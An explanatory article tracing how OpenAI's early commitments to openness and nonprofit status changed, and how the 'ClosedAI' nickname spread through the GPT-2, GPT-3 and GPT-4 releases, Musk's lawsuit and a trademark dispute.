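# "ClosedAI": the mocking nickname for OpenAI

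## What was open about OpenAI, and what changed?

"ClosedAI" is a mocking nickname for OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. People who use it mean that the company's name has become false, because OpenAI set out to share its work and now keeps much of it private. The joke dates from about 2019 and spread widely in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and published almost nothing about how it had built the model.

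Whether the nickname is fair depends partly on what OpenAI had promised. That is fairly easy to check, because an American charity has to put its purposes in writing.

### What OpenAI put in writing

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders were the engineer Greg Brockman, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, and the laboratory's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who is now its chief executive. OpenAI (2015) announced on 11 December that its goal was to advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", as papers, blog posts or code, and that "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world". Backers had pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI (2025) later told a court that it received about $133.2 million in donations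 between 2016 and 2020.

OpenAI said it would encourage people to publish, but the press took this as a promise to publish everything. Fortune's *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015) said that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available. Some of the later disappointment probably stems from that reading.

OpenAI's founders qualified their hope for broad access to AI with safety from the start. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release on the day, with the hope that AI would be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same ending from OpenAI's site a day later. The announcement now on OpenAI's website says only "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The omission of "safely" is odd, because the word helps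 OpenAI's case.

The legal commitment is in the certificate of incorporation that OpenAI filed in Delaware three days before the announcement. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charities includes a copy. Under the certificate, "the corporation will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In the strict sense, to open source something is to release it with what others need to study, use, change and share it. The words "will seek to" and "when applicable" weaken the commitment, and the certificate contains no test of when open sourcing is applicable. The next sentence states without qualification that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person".

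OpenAI was less guarded in its 2016 application to the Internal Revenue Service for charitable status. Thalia Beaty of the Associated Press later reviewed the application in a story that a blog reposted as *The Ultimate Objective Is to Make AI Self-Aware & Autonomous* (Beaty, 2024). She reported that OpenAI committed to releasing its results regularly and giving the public its software "under open source software licenses", but meant to keep ownership of its intellectual property. OpenAI could do both, because an owner can license its software to the public, but keeping ownership also left it free to stop doing so.

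These commitments then weakened at different speeds. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) compared the mission statements in the nonprofit's yearly tax filings. He found that the first included a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", which OpenAI dropped in 2018. The phrase about being unconstrained by financial return stayed until OpenAI left it out of the filing for 2024.

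In 2018, OpenAI also published its Charter, a statement of principles that Euronews (2026) compared with the company's newer ones. In it, OpenAI said its mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI said it was publishing most of its research at the time, but wrote that "we expect that safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". It expected to share more research on safety, policy and standards.

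OpenAI gave that warning before it withheld its GPT-2 language model in 2019 and before it had any investors to please, and its founders had discussed sharing less in a private email as early as 2016. The safety argument is therefore hard to dismiss as an excuse invented after the fact. But safety and security are the only reasons for secrecy in the Charter. OpenAI did not tell the public there that it might also withhold things to keep them from competitors or to protect income.

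In April 2020, OpenAI replaced the open-source clause in its certificate with one saying it will seek to "distribute" its technology "for the public benefit when applicable". The new clause keeps the old one's hedges but no longer mentions open sourcing. A company can distribute a technology without open sourcing it, for example by selling access to it.

### From charity to public benefit corporation

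Under the 2015 certificate, OpenAI had no stock, and none of its income or assets could benefit a private person. By 2017 its founders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they wanted. They responded by creating a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which they announced on 11 March 2019. OpenAI (2019) said it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. It called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company.

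The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even at the expense of their own stakes. Only a minority of the board could hold such stakes, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Each investor could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, set at 100 for the first round, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit.

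An investor who put in $10 million, the example TechCrunch used at the time, could receive at most 100 times that amount, or $1 billion. If the stake returns $900 million, the investor keeps all of it. If it returns $1.5 billion, the investor keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $500 million. TechCrunch could see why some people thought the structure was "limited" in name only, and suggested that a multiple of 10 or 20 might have achieved many of the same goals. OpenAI answered that, if it succeeded, AGI would create "orders of magnitude more value" than the company would owe to investors and staff. It also expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds.

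OpenAI did offer lower profit caps, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, issued in January 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 with rights to profits of up to $20 billion, or 20 times its money. Its investments of $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023 were capped at 6 times, or $12 billion and $60 billion. But the 2023 cap was to rise by 20 percent a year from January 2025, which would double it in about four years. For the 2019 partnership as a whole, the cap was "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would receive leftover profit only beyond that point.

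The order includes two other facts that are more relevant to openness than the cap. After setting up the subsidiary, OpenAI moved all its employees into it, along with "substantially all" of the intellectual property that the nonprofit had developed. Under a 2019 agreement, OpenAI also gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to commercialise one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. OpenAI accepted this restriction because it needed money, and did not cite safety as a reason.

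The profit cap did not last either. In May 2023 Altman told Congress that "binding legal commitments" capped the profits of investors and employees. A year and a half later OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, which, according to The Fletcher School, would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional business with uncapped shares. OpenAI's first plan for this conversion would also have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, compared Altman's testimony with the plan and asked why safeguards that were important in 2023 had become obstacles in 2024.

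In May 2025, OpenAI backed down and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) argued that the revised plan would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history, with charitable funding that kept pace with the company's revenues and profits.

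OpenAI adopted its new structure in October 2025 and describes it in *Our structure*. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

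OpenAI does not mention the old cap in that account, but the structure it describes rules one out. All holders now own "the same type of traditional stock", which rises in value with the company, so an investor whose $10 million stake grows to $1.5 billion keeps all of it.

Whether this was a bad deal for the nonprofit depends on how well OpenAI does. As a rough illustration, suppose the old cap was exactly $250 billion and the Foundation's stake stays at 26 percent. If total returns reach $300 billion, the nonprofit would get $50 billion under the old rule and $78 billion under the new one. The two rules give it the same amount at about $338 billion. At $1 trillion, it would get $750 billion under the old rule and $260 billion under the new one. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price grows more than tenfold over 15 years. That would narrow the gap,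 but these figures leave it out. The cap was meant for the case in which AGI made OpenAI extremely rich, and in that case the public's share is now likely to be smaller.

The critics won some concessions on control. The California Attorney General (2025) let the restructuring go ahead on the conditions that the nonprofit keep control and that the company's directors consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. Not for Private Gain acknowledged that the company's certificate now includes the charitable mission, which OpenAI's original proposal had not guaranteed. The nonprofit's independence in practice is less clear, since almost all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Not for Private Gain (2026) found it encouraging that the Foundation's safety committee had delayed a model by asking for more data, but saw warning signs that the nonprofit's oversight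 was weaker than the agreements intended.

### Four meanings of "open"

So far "open" has covered several different things, and it helps to pull them apart.

One is **publishing methods**: telling other researchers how a system works, in enough detail for them to check it or build on it.

Another form of openness is **releasing code and weights**. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever has them can run and alter the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not its maker also publishes the training data and code. Many people call such models open source, though strictly they qualify only if the release includes what others need to study and change them. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model through a service, often an API, which is a connection that outside programs use to send requests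 to the model. OpenAI took this route with GPT-3 in 2020. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year shows that it first admitted only selected developers and reviewed every app before launch.

Openness can also mean **nonprofit ownership**, which concerns who collects the money and whose interests come first. It can also mean **wide access to the benefits**, which concerns how many people can use the technology or otherwise gain from it.

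None of these guarantees the others. A charity can withhold every model it trains, a for-profit company can release its weights, and a closed model can serve many people who never learn how it works. This distinction helps explain the 2020 amendment to the certificate, which moved OpenAI's legal commitment away from releasing code and towards providing access.

| Meaning of "open" | OpenAI in 2016 | OpenAI in late 2026 |
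|---|---|---|
| Publishing methods | Strongly encouraged staff to publish; promised to share any patents | Publishes selectively; keeps back much of how it builds its leading models |
| Releasing code and weights | Would "seek to open source" technology "when applicable" | Keeps the weights of its leading models; released some open-weight models in 2025 |
| Ownership free of profit | Nonprofit with no shareholders | For-profit public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control, with no cap on investors' returns |
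| Wide access to the benefits | A hope for future AI, "as is possible safely" | A central aim, which it pursues mainly through its own services |

OpenAI now bases its claim to openness mostly on the last row. Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that the company wants to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", and that power over the technology should not sit with "a small handful of companies". People can use a model through OpenAI's services, but they cannot inspect it or keep a copy, and they remain dependent on OpenAI's terms. That may be open enough for people who care mainly about access, but it will not satisfy those who wanted the code.

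## When did people start saying "ClosedAI", and why did GPT-4 spread it?

The people who wanted the code had a clear reason to complain on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld most of it. Critics made much the same joke in September 2020, when OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, and again in March 2023, when it released GPT-4, though they were not always objecting to the same thing.

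### GPT-2: withheld, then released

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. The full model had 1.5 billion weights and could continue a prompt for several paragraphs, although it often took a few tries to get a good result. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text, but held back the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

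OpenAI called this "an experiment" and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

The jokes started the same day. The earliest dated example found so far is a tweet by the machine-learning engineer Chip Huyen, quoted by the technology site Packt Hub. She asked whether researchers had to sacrifice transparency for safety, and whether the decision was a sign of "progress towards Closed AI". Huyen wrote it as two words and may have meant the whole field, so this is closer to a pun than a nickname, and others may have made it earlier. Another Twitter user told OpenAI that day that it might as well call itself "AIGatekeeper", in a tweet that The Next Web reproduced. In *A new, more powerful model by OpenAI*, a thread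 on the forum of the AI teaching group fast.ai, someone asked, "Time to change their marketing name?"

These people used "open" to mean releasing code and weights. OpenAI had described its method well enough that others soon copied it.

Some researchers were also annoyed by how OpenAI handled the publicity. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model before the announcement, and the researcher Matt Gardner said he knew of no researchers who had seen it. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers suspected OpenAI of trying to create hype, while people in AI policy were mostly pleased that someone had begun to work out norms for publishing risky research.

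Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), published in The Gradient, an online magazine he helped edit. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about a virus does not protect anyone from it, so society has to restrict access. But people who know how easily photos can be faked are harder to fool, and Zhang expected them to become just as sceptical of machine-written text.

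Zhang also thought GPT-2 was too weak to help a malicious person much. In one of OpenAI's showcase samples, a news story about English-speaking unicorns, the animals seem to have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He worried more that other labs would copy OpenAI's secrecy and make research harder to check. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

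Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in the same magazine with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He didn't find the comparison to Photoshop reassuring, because people mostly inform each other in words and use pictures to back them up. His main fear was astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. The fake comments in an earlier US campaign against net neutrality had been easy to spot because nearly all of them followed the same formats. With a model like GPT-2, a campaigner could easily make every comment different.

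Zelikman considered several ways the public might adapt, including verifying every user's identity and trusting only a small circle of people, and saw a serious drawback in each. He still wanted nonprofit researchers to have the model, under contract and for defined purposes.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, took neither side. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated the cost of copying the model. OpenAI had trained GPT-2's predecessor in a month on 8 graphics processors (GPUs). GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so he guessed it would need 80 GPUs for a month. Renting ten 8-GPU servers for a month at $7.34 an hour each costs about $53,000. Howard rounded this to around $50,000, then doubled it to around $100,000 to allow for trial and error.

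By Howard's reasoning, withholding the model could hold back defenders more than the most serious attackers, because a government that wants to disrupt an election can easily find $100,000, while a small organisation that wants to study or detect its propaganda may not be able to. But he also compared a sudden release to a "zero-day" in computer security, where someone exposes a flaw before anyone has had time to prepare for it. He wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model.

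The three disagreed less than the titles suggest. None thought OpenAI could keep the technology to itself for long, and Zelikman expected a copy online within a few months. They disagreed mainly about what people would do with the delay. Zelikman hoped lawmakers would use it to write rules. Zhang thought the public would learn more from models that anyone could use.

In May OpenAI adopted a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions while watching for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gave the timetable: a model with 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. The paper presented the February decision as the first step in that process, although OpenAI's February announcement contained no plan to release the larger versions.

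By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues described two attempts by students. A student at the Technical University of Munich decided not to publish his copy after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Between August and November, other developers released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI still kept to its schedule because it wanted to give the field a complete test case.

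OpenAI released the full model on 5 November 2019, to headlines such as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). The company reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing spam and phishing, but no code or actual cases.

This is weaker evidence than it may sound. OpenAI had mostly been watching public forums, where Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged it could easily miss governments and sophisticated criminals. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that, with some further training, GPT-2 could produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI was also still withholding the full model during those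 nine months, so we can't infer from the lack of misuse what would have happened if it had released everything in February.

Releasing the full model probably added little risk, though. A version half as large had been public since August, and people surveyed by Cornell researchers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible, at 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72 for the smaller version.

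By the end of 2019 anyone could download GPT-2's weights, so critics who still wanted to call OpenAI closed needed another example.

### GPT-3: an exclusive licence for Microsoft

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a detailed paper in May 2020 and opened an API to the model in June, but it did not release the weights. On 22 September, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft "for their own products and services".

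Microsoft said it had licensed GPT-3 "exclusively", which made the deal sound broader than it was. Outside developers could keep using GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, and OpenAI said the licence had "no impact" on them, but they could not get the model itself. The technology site GeekWire reported that only Microsoft would have access to GPT-3's code and "underlying advances". That is too strong if the advances include the main ideas, because OpenAI had already published them. The companies did not disclose the licence's terms, so outsiders could not check exactly what Microsoft had bought.

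When GeekWire asked local experts what they thought, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, answered that "OpenAI should be renamed ClosedAI", because "for all intents and purposes they are a for-profit company". He used the nickname in its familiar form, but he meant that OpenAI had stopped behaving like a charity, and his reason had nothing to do with code. OpenAI had set up its capped-profit subsidiary a year and a half earlier.

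Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, defended the deal. He thought OpenAI was "still working to benefit humanity" and had needed to become more commercial to compete with corporate laboratories. He also said Microsoft was better set up to handle licensing. He disagreed with Etzioni about whether a company gives up its mission by earning the money it needs for research.

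Domingos also thought GPT-3 was a scaled-up version of existing technology rather than a fundamental advance, "as OpenAI's paper on it makes clear". He could judge this from outside the company because OpenAI had explained how it built the model.

A third person in the same article used "open" in another way. Greg Gottesman, whose Seattle startup studio was building prototypes on GPT-3, hoped that "the platform will remain open". He already had access and wanted to keep it. A closed model was good enough for him as long as OpenAI let him use it. Losing access was a real concern at the time, since the API was still in a test phase with a waiting list.

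The joke was common by then. The software news site InfoQ noted in *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* that "many commenters have joked" that OpenAI should change its name to "ClosedAI". InfoQ connected the joke to the exclusive licence and to OpenAI's reluctance to release its trained models, rather than to profit, so people were using the nickname to make two separate accusations in the same week.

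### GPT-4: a technical report without the technical details

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with the 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report*. In it, the company gave only a bare outline of how it had trained the model, and declined to disclose the model's size or design, the hardware and amount of computing used, or how it had put together the training data. It cited as its reasons "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4".

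*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) had disclosed most of the details about GPT-3 that OpenAI now withheld about GPT-4. The table compares the two. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

| | GPT-3 paper, 2020 | GPT-4 report, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 175 billion weights in 96 layers | Withheld |
| Design | GPT-2's design, with one stated change | A "Transformer-style model", the standard type; nothing more |
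| Training data | Five sources, with the share of each: 60 percent filtered web pages, 3 percent Wikipedia and so on | Public data and data licensed from others; no list |
| Amount of training | 300 billion tokens | Withheld |
| Hardware | V100 GPUs in a cluster that Microsoft provided | Withheld |
| Training method | Next-word prediction, with batch sizes and learning rates | Next-word prediction, then fine-tuning with human feedback; no settings |
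| Weights | Not released | Not released |

The GPT-3 paper was not completely open either. Two of its five data sources were collections of books that Brown and colleagues called only "Books1" and "Books2". But they were frank about their mistakes. For example, they admitted that a bug had kept them from removing all the test questions from the training data, and that retraining the model would have cost too much.

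The GPT-4 report contains plenty of information, mostly about what the model can do. OpenAI published exam scores, test results in many languages and a long account of the model's risks. It also open-sourced the software it used to run such tests, and promised to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how much to disclose.

One part of the report shows how OpenAI could present a scientific result and still keep the key number to itself. It wanted to know in advance how well GPT-4 would predict text, so it trained much smaller models and fitted a curve to their results:

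$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here $L$ is the model's final error, $C$ is the amount of computing used in training, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants that OpenAI estimated from the small models, which used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. $c$ is the error that no amount of computing would remove. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final error, but OpenAI plotted computing as a fraction of GPT-4's total. Readers can see that the prediction worked, but they can't tell how much computing went into GPT-4 or repeat the test.

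In 2023, critics complained that OpenAI had not published its methods for GPT-4. The company had also withheld GPT-3's weights, but it had explained how it made that model.

Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic AI, posted the key paragraph on Twitter on the day of the release. In his thread, copied in *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (Schmidt, 2023), he wrote that "we can call it shut on Open AI". He thought the thread became popular because he was one of the first to pick out that passage. He argued that outsiders couldn't work out what biases the model had picked up, or where people should avoid using it, without knowing the training data. He had little faith in OpenAI's judgement on this because it had chosen web pages for GPT-2 by how many upvotes their links received on Reddit.

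Schmidt also suspected a motive that OpenAI had not mentioned. Artists were suing Stability AI for training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on their work. Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* explained that Stable Diffusion's training data was public, so people could look up whether their images were in it. Schmidt pointed out that people can't easily bring such a case if they don't know what is in the data. He had no direct evidence that this influenced OpenAI, though the company did have that incentive to keep its data secret.

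Other researchers told Vice that the report did not count as science. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, said it was hard to rely on results she couldn't verify or replicate. She also objected that OpenAI had left out the energy cost of training and the hours human evaluators had worked. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University found the title "technical report" misleading because the report contained no technical details.

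*OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) quotes a narrower complaint from Walid Magdy, a fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London. He tweeted that he didn't mind OpenAI sharing nothing about the model, "but at least rename the company from @OpenAI to ClosedAI". This is probably the fairest form of the joke. Many companies keep their methods secret, and few people mock them for it, because their names don't imply openness.

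Emad Mostaque, then the chief executive of Stability AI, changed the company link in his Twitter profile to "actuallyopenai.com". He also offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who wanted to work on open-source AI instead. He had a point, since his company had made its image generator, Stable Diffusion, open source. But he was using the joke to recruit staff from OpenAI, whose DALL-E 2 competed with Stable Diffusion.

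Mollman found that others were also suggesting "ClosedAI", and that the irony of OpenAI's name came up several times when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked his followers what to ask Altman. Elon Musk had been making a similar complaint since February. OpenAI did not reply to Fortune's request for comment, but Ilya Sutskever defended the secrecy in interviews that week.

Nobody seems to have counted how often people used the nickname before and after GPT-4, but two things help explain why it caught on. ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous a few months earlier, so far more people were paying attention than in 2019. Critics also had a single sentence to quote. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, it cited only the risk of misuse, which was consistent with its Charter. In that sentence from 2023, it admitted that competition was also a reason and listed it before safety, so even people who accepted the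 safety argument could object.

By mid-2025 the word had also appeared in a defense of OpenAI. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, arguing that OpenAI had a right to a for-profit arm, used it as the name of an imaginary rival. Without a for-profit arm, the reader argued, the employees would all "quit and join ClosedAI down the street", and the charity would be left with "no money and no influence".

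## How did Elon Musk use the nickname, and what did the courts decide?

Elon Musk is the best-known person to call OpenAI "ClosedAI", and he sued the company over the complaint behind the joke. OpenAI responded by publishing some of his old emails, which embarrassed both sides. The federal judge who heard his case was also hearing OpenAI's separate dispute over the name "OpenAI" with a man who owned the web address open.ai.

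### From a tweet to a lawsuit

Musk stepped down as OpenAI's co-chair in February 2018. CNN reported that the official reason was a possible conflict with Tesla's growing work on AI. In September 2020, two days after OpenAI announced Microsoft's licence for GPT-3, he tweeted that this "does seem like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He was probably complaining about who controlled the model rather than about secret methods, since OpenAI had already published a detailed paper on GPT-3.

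In February 2023 Musk made a broader claim, tweeting that he had named the company "Open" AI because it was supposed to be open source, and that it had become a closed-source business effectively controlled by Microsoft. The founders' emails from the time could support or contradict his claim about what they had meant by the name.

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He said in his complaint that OpenAI had become "a closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). He relied on what he called the Founding Agreement, under which, he said, OpenAI would be a nonprofit and would open source its technology unless safety was a reason not to. OpenAI's lawyers called the agreement "a fiction Musk has conjured" in a filing (Fortune, 2024) and said he wanted the fruits of an enterprise he had abandoned.

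OpenAI published the emails on 5 March. Musk replied on X, "Change your name to ClosedAI and I will drop the lawsuit." NDTV reported that he added that OpenAI needed to "stop living a lie". He also posted a photograph of Altman with an OpenAI guest badge, altered to put "ClosedAI" on the badge. The original was taken in November 2023, in the few days after OpenAI's board fired Altman. According to Know Your Meme, a site that catalogues internet jokes, Musk's version got 158,000 likes in five hours.

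The offer was presumably a joke, and it would have given Musk much less than he sought in his lawsuit. OpenAI could have accepted it and kept its closed models, its investors and its deal with Microsoft. Musk would have got only a more honest name for the company, which is roughly what Walid Magdy had asked for a year earlier.

### What Musk agreed to in 2016

Ilya Sutskever sent the most important email here to Musk, Altman and Brockman on 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence, includes it with its context. Someone had sent Musk a blog post that questioned whether AI should be open, and Sutskever summarised its argument. According to his summary, if an AI begins to improve too quickly for anyone to react, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then an unscrupulous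 person with enough hardware could easily build the unsafe kind if OpenAI had open-sourced everything.

Sutskever agreed and wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to its goal. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup."

OpenAI (2024) took this to show that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". That seems right, and it is hard to reconcile with his February 2023 tweet. He may well have had open source in mind when he chose the name, but within weeks of the launch he had agreed to a different definition, and he was still helping to fund OpenAI in 2017.

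The email became more awkward for Musk when he argued in his lawsuit that GPT-4 already amounted to AGI. If he was right, GPT-4 was the sort of system about which he had agreed OpenAI should share less.

But Musk did not agree to secrecy for commercial reasons. Sutskever's reason for secrecy was safety, for which Musk's version of the Founding Agreement also made an exception, and he did not mention competitors or investors. So "Yup" does not help defend OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-4's details partly because of "the competitive landscape", or its promise to Microsoft not to open source a particular model for a year. Musk also may not have weighed each of the email's several claims before giving his one-word answer.

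The exchange was also private. It can count against Musk, but the researchers who joined OpenAI in 2016 and its other donors had only the public announcement to rely on, in which OpenAI said it would encourage staff to publish.

OpenAI's post quoted Sutskever's sentence only up to "share the science" and replaced the rest with an ellipsis. VentureBeat printed the full sentence, in which he said sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". The omitted part is more damaging to OpenAI than to Musk. Big Technology's *After Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that openness had been "more of a recruiting tactic than a dedication to open source".

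That judgement goes a little too far. A policy can be sincere and still help with hiring, and OpenAI went on to publish a great deal of research. But recruitment is the only reason for sharing that Sutskever gave in that sentence, and people who joined because of the openness could not have known he expected it to be temporary.

OpenAI also responded to the complaint about profit in its post. According to the company, Musk agreed in late 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, and wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. He stopped his funding during the negotiations, and the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries. Musk then suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla, and forwarded an email proposing that Tesla serve as OpenAI's "cash cow". In a later timeline, OpenAI added that Musk had created a for-profit company for OpenAI in 2017, with "Open"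 in its name.

All this makes Musk a poor spokesman for the idea that OpenAI should never have sought profit, but it doesn't discredit critics who never wanted to own the company.

### Musk's own AI company

Musk started a competitor, xAI, in March 2023, about a month after he complained that OpenAI had become closed source. xAI was a for-profit company, and its Grok model was also closed when he sued OpenAI in February 2024.

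On 17 March 2024, less than three weeks after Musk filed the suit, xAI released the weights of Grok-1, a 314-billion-parameter model, under a standard open-source licence, but did not release the training data. In August 2025 it released the weights of Grok 2, about a year after launching that model, when it was already selling Grok 4. Grok 2's licence forbids using the model to train other large models, so it is not open source in the strict sense. Musk said at the time that Grok 3 would follow in about six months.

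For a while, xAI had a better record than OpenAI of releasing model weights. OpenAI released no large language model's weights between GPT-2 in 2019 and its open-weight models in August 2025. But by the time xAI released these two models, keeping them secret was probably less commercially valuable, and it kept its newest models closed, much as OpenAI does. xAI is more open than OpenAI was in 2023, but it falls well short of the openness Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning.

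### A trial that ended on timing

Musk withdrew the state lawsuit and filed a new one in federal court in August 2024 (OpenAI, 2025). The case went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in the Northern District of California. In January 2026 she refused OpenAI's request to decide the case without a trial.

Musk testified first, in late April. He presented himself as a defender of AI safety, while OpenAI argued that he had been happy with a for-profit company as long as he expected to control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

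OpenAI maintained that nobody had promised to open source everything. In its April 2025 answer to the suit, OpenAI (2025) said its "one mission" since its founding had been to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The hedged wording of the open-source clause in the 2015 certificate partly supports OpenAI, but the clause was still a commitment, and OpenAI's description of its mission leaves it out.

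OpenAI's name came up at the end of Musk's cross-examination. He testified that in 2020, after the Microsoft deal, he told Altman that OpenAI looked "hypocritical" and should change its name. AIChief's *"At least change the name," Musk says he told Altman*, a repost of The Verge's live coverage, quotes his explanation for not suing then: "He reassured me they were staying on mission."

This testimony helped Musk by showing that he had cared about the name long before he had a rival company to promote. It was also risky, because the law limits how long people can wait to sue once they know, or ought to know, that someone has wronged them. Musk was telling the court that he had seen a problem in 2020, nearly four years before he filed the federal case. His reason for waiting was that Altman had reassured him.

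On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury, whose verdict did not bind the judge, found that Musk had sued too late. News reports treated the verdict as the end of the matter. For example, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) described it as ending a $150 billion lawsuit.

The jurors did not decide whether Musk's accusation was true, though a headline like that can easily suggest they found it false. They found that he had sued too late, which leaves open whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose, including whatever it had promised about openness.

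After the verdict, Musk was still accusing Altman of stealing an open-source AI charity, in an argument on X that The Next Web's *'Scam Altman'* described.

### The other Open AI

When Musk's case reached Gonzalez Rogers, she had already been hearing a trademark dispute over OpenAI's name since 2023. The dispute was between OpenAI and Guy Ravine, a programmer who had bought the domain open.ai in March 2015, nine months before OpenAI's launch. Ravine wanted to build tools that would let people work on AI together.

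Ravine applied to register "Open AI" as a trademark on 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI announced its existence. The trademark office refused, partly because the words merely described his service, but in 2017 he got the name onto a secondary register for marks that do not qualify for full protection. OpenAI later failed to register its own name. Ravine had alerted the office to his earlier registration, according to *ChatGPT* (2025), an article in the law journal Fordham IPLJ. OpenAI sued him in August 2023, and in February 2024 Gonzalez Rogers ordered him to stop using the name while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, upheld her order that November in *OpenAI, Inc. v. Open Artificial Intelligence, Inc* (2024), with one of the three judges dissenting.

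Ravine countersued in May 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of stealing his idea. The Fashion Law's *OpenAI's Same-Named Rival Fires Back With Trademark Counterclaims* (2024) also reported his argument that "OpenAI" was "impermissibly misdescriptive" for a company with closed models. He reportedly asked the court to make OpenAI change its "deceptive and misleading name to ClosedAI or a different more appropriate name". This was apparently the same change Musk had sought in his offer on X two months earlier.

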